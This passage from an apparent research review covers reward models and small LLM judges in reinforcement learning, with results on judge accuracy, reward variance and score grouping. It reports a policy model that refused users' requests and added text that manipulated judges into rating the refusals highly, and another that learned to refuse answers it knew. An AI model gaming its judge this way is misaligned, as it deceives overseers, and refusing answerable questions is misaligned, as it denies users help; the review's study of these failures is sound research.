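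With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, and it rose much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the Llama policy model trained with the 4-billion judge was refusing users' requests and adding text that led judges to rate the refusals highly. The same behavior earned high creative writing scores from GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy model scored 89.6% in that category, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

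The gold judge therefore had the same weakness as the small judges it had taught, so we cannot conclude from its scores that reasoning judges prevent over-optimization. This is arguably worse for a developer than ordinary reward hacking, because checking the results with a stronger judge would not reveal the problem, although reading a sample of responses would.

Reasoning alone did not produce the high gold scores. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without the gold judge's reasoning to imitate, led to the same reward hacking as non-reasoning judges. Shorter reasoning also worked less well. Judges that wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens had agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively, and policy models trained with the 43-token and 200-token judges did not, on average, reach the gold scores of those trained with the 982-token judge.

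The reasoning judges needed a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train each policy model and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours, so the judge alone took about 3,840 GPU hours. Judges that compared responses in pairs took about six times as long as judges that scored them one at a time.

### What a policy model inherits from its judge

A policy model can pick up its judge's biases from rewards, just as a student can pick up its teacher's biases from labels. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined which of a judge's errors affect the policy model's responses to questions outside the training set. In 814 training runs, policy models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering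 had a higher expected reward only if the judge accepted the answer more than half the time.

Verdicts on single answers had little effect on how the policy model answered other questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded the wrong answers of the policy model trained on its verdicts 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. Correct verdicts had similarly little effect on new questions, where rewards from an answer key or from Claude Sonnet 5.5 corrected only about one answer in a hundred.

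When a judge rejected most correct answers in one category, the model learned to refuse nearly all questions in that category. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama 3.1 8B got twelve right, but a strict 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. At that rate, a correct answer receives an average reward of about 0.08, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know". After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it had known, none of which were in the training set. It still named nearly all present-day capitals. With the words "I don't know" blocked, it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

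To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve answers. With a fairly lenient set of verdicts, accepting all twelve answers led to 5% refusals, and rejecting all twelve led to 90%. With a stricter set, rejecting only four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

The policy model was also more extreme than its judges. Llama refused to name 62 to 95% of the former capitals that a strict judge would have accepted. A distilled student can similarly exaggerate a slight preference for long answers. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges rejected the same answers. The problem was not visible in the overall figures, because Llama and Qwen withheld about as many known answers as policy models trained with equally frequent random rejections. However, their refusals fell mostly in a few categories.

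These results seem to conflict with Wang's, where the judge's acceptance of wrong answers also rose on new problems. The length of the answers may explain the difference. Unlike a two-word answer, a solution in several sentences can become more convincing in ways that apply to any problem. Yue and Vance did find that rewards for an answer's form, such as its length, carry over to new questions. They also penalized drift from the original model, which Wang did not.

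A judge may be unnecessary for teaching a model when to abstain. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained model and used the majority answer as the key if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Training on this vote came within 0.2 points of training on the true answer key, on a 100-point scale, and the policy models kept about nine in ten of the former capitals. The method worked less well for one overconfident model, which needed a stricter threshold, so developers still need some labeled questions to set the threshold. Where a judge is necessary, Yue and Vance recommend taking answers that the model gives consistently and counting the judge's rejections by category before training.

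### Newer models and unfamiliar questions

A judge can also become less accurate when the models it evaluates change, even if nothing is optimized against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters to pick the correct one of two solutions written by the same model. The "weak" models that wrote the solutions were mostly older and solved 17 to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while the "strong" ones solved 42 to 50%.

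Judges trained on weak models' solutions were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on strong models' solutions than on weak ones. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this drop, because eight of the nine judges trained on strong models' solutions were more accurate on those than on weak models' solutions. Retraining on strong models' solutions improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Singh and colleagues write that the largest gain came from the 24-billion-parameter judge trained with DPO, a method that learns from good and bad verdicts together. However, their charts show that this judge gained 4.4 points and an 8-billion-parameter judge gained 7.6, so there is little evidence that larger judges benefit more.

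Replacing an old judge with a retrained one is fairly safe. On weak models' solutions, the retrained judges scored between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than the old ones. For two of the three models, updating an old judge with new data worked about as well on strong solutions as training a new one from scratch.

Judges often lost more accuracy on new questions than on solutions from new writers. Singh and colleagues tested judges on fresh solutions to training questions and on solutions to unseen questions. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 cases. The loss reached 10.2 points for the 24-billion-parameter judge, which had the largest loss under most training methods. A developer who tests a judge on familiar questions may therefore overestimate its accuracy considerably, and using a larger judge does not prevent this.

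Both changes can happen within one reinforcement learning run, as the policy model improves and works through new prompts. Singh and colleagues used fixed sets of solutions, so they did not measure how fast a judge becomes outdated during such a run. The distilled driving evaluator failed on harder scenes, which suggests that a judge can become outdated quickly.

### Which tasks small judges can handle, and what reasoning costs

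Small judges do well when they can compare an answer with a reference. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 64,824 verdicts each. The judges saw the correct answer and decided whether a solution was right, either in at most 10 tokens or after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Judge | 10 tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens |
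|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.6 | 87.2 |

Qwen3 judges improve little above about 4 billion parameters. The best judges were right 92 to 97% of the time on mathematics, where they mostly had to match a number to a reference answer. These figures are weak evidence of how well judges work without a reference. In Wang's experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, which had no reference, accepted about half of all wrong solutions by the end of training.

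Reasoning made 8 of 13 judges worse on mathematics but improved 8 of 13 on general tasks. On WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, it raised Qwen3 4B's score from 71.4% to 94.6%. Reasoning seems even more useful for grading conversations. Phi-4 was the best judge of right and wrong answers but came ninth on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.21 with those of much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason, came first with 0.57.

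Combining judges barely helped. The best panel of three reached 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone, and letting judges debate lowered accuracy. Telling judges to be lenient reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10.2 points but had almost no effect on Qwen3 14B.

Reasoning helps more clearly when the judge has no reference. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on RewardBench with reasoning off and on. Each cell gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

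| Judge | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64.0, 83.0 | 44.5, 46.6 | 47.8, 48.1 | 51.5, 70.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5, 93.0 | 46.6, 60.1 | 71.6, 71.7 | 65.8, 86.9 |
| 4 billion | 95.1, 96.1 | 60.1, 78.8 | 84.2, 87.7 | 77.1, 96.1 |

The smallest judge is worse than guessing on difficult chat and safety, with or without reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and needed 1.8 times as many calculations. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised it by only 4.5 points and needed about 8 times as many. For safety, a list of criteria worked better than reasoning (95.3% against 87.7%), probably because safety verdicts depend on following a policy.

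Reasoning can partly make up for a judge's small size. With reasoning, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge averages 77.9, close to the 79.1 of the 4-billion-parameter judge without it, and uses roughly three quarters of the calculations. But the number of calculations understates how long reasoning takes, since tokens take longer to write than to read. Laddha and colleagues overstate the saving from short verdicts when they put it at nearly 800 times. That figure would be right only if the judge used all 8,192 tokens and processing the prompt took no computation.

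### Why the most accurate reward model may train slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that a reward model used in training needs more than accuracy. It also needs enough reward variance, meaning that its scores must differ among the responses the policy model is likely to write.

Take a policy model that has two possible responses to a prompt and writes the better one with probability p. If the reward model's margin between them is m, then

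reward variance = p(1 − p)m²

slope of the expected reward = p(1 − p)m

The slope determines how fast training shifts the policy model toward the response with the higher score. Suppose p is 0.5 for every prompt. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly with a margin of 0.01 gives a slope of 0.0025. A second has a margin of 0.8 but ranks one pair in five backwards. Its slope is 0.2 on every prompt, but it favors the worse response on a fifth of them, so the average slope toward better responses is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12. At the start of training, the less accurate reward model improves the policy model 48 times as fast.

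Variance also depends on the policy model. If the policy writes one response 99% of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, and a margin of 0.8 gives a slope of only 0.008. A reward model can therefore work well for one policy model and poorly for another. Razin and colleagues prove that the time to reach a given improvement grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times lower makes this minimum time 10 times as long.

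In the main experiment, a public reward model served as the ground truth, and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy model trained against several other reward models. One ranked responses exactly as the ground truth did, so its accuracy was perfect, but its scores were squeezed together, with a variance of 0.111. The others had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and accuracies of only 59 to 66% on the policy model's own responses. The policy model improved significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. Over the first pass through the data, improvement in the ground-truth reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy model's responses, and 0.94 with a combination of the two.

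These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. The advantage of inaccurate reward models also fades with longer training, when true quality levels off sooner and may fall, as in other cases of over-optimization. In a test with public reward models, training with the highest-variance one produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best policy model. For best-of-N, which uses only the ranking, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

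So a small reward model with wide margins may be good enough for a short training run, even if a larger one beats it on benchmarks. This could be one reason Malik and colleagues got about equally good policy models from reward models with very different scores.

### How coarser scores can reduce reward hacking

Wide score margins between equally good responses are harmful. When scoring answers to a question that asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles that year. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who did not win a title there that year. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity. They argue against simply maximizing reward variance, because variance between good and bad responses helps training, but the policy model can exploit variance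 among equally good ones.

GRPO can make the problem worse. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. This should help when all margins are small, but it also enlarges meaningless differences. Suppose four equally good responses score 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, with higher scores for more cautious wording. The standard deviation is 0.11, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and training pushes the policy model strongly toward cautious wording. If all four responses get the same score instead, every advantage is zero. A bad response in the same group can still get a lower score, so training still discourages it.

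To decide which responses should share a score, Viswanathan and colleagues run the reward model four times, each time with a random 2% of its internal values switched off. The more a response's score varies between runs, the more uncertain it is. They group responses if every pair in the group is likely enough to differ by less than a set amount, and the group's rank becomes the reward for its responses. For the Skywork models, each pair needed at least an 80% chance of differing by less than 10 points. Two responses that score 2 and 8, each with a standard deviation of 3, have an 83% chance, so they can share a group.

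In a controlled test, researchers trained a reward model on preference pairs. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred response followed the instructions, and in the other 20%, it only used more hedging words such as "possibly". A policy model trained on the raw scores hedged more and more and got worse at following instructions. A policy model trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions.

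Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with four public reward models at two strengths of KL penalty and tested it on three benchmarks, giving 24 comparisons. Grouped scores were better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of these, and they report that grouped scores were never significantly worse. But each result averages only three runs, and a single failed run can make the standard deviation very large. With one Skywork model, the average on the mathematics benchmark MATH fell from 51.6 to 33.4 with grouped scores, which does not count as significantly worse because the standard deviation was 28.3.

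Some of the gains only reduce the harm done by training. With a reward model from the GRM series and a weak KL penalty, grouping raised the MATH score from 39.5 to 45.9, still below the 47.2 that Llama scored before any training. Grouping also made training about 15% slower.

Grouping also discards some real differences. On a part of RewardBench 2 where prompts can have several correct answers, the GRM model separated good responses from bad ones 97.0% of the time with raw scores and 82.6% with grouped scores. However, grouping increased how often it treated equally good responses as equal from 41.4% to 78.5%. This trade-off may be worthwhile in reinforcement learning, but best-of-N needs a single winner, so grouped scores would leave more ties to break. Grouping scores is also different from quantizing weights, and these experiments give no evidence that quantization would reduce reward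 hacking.
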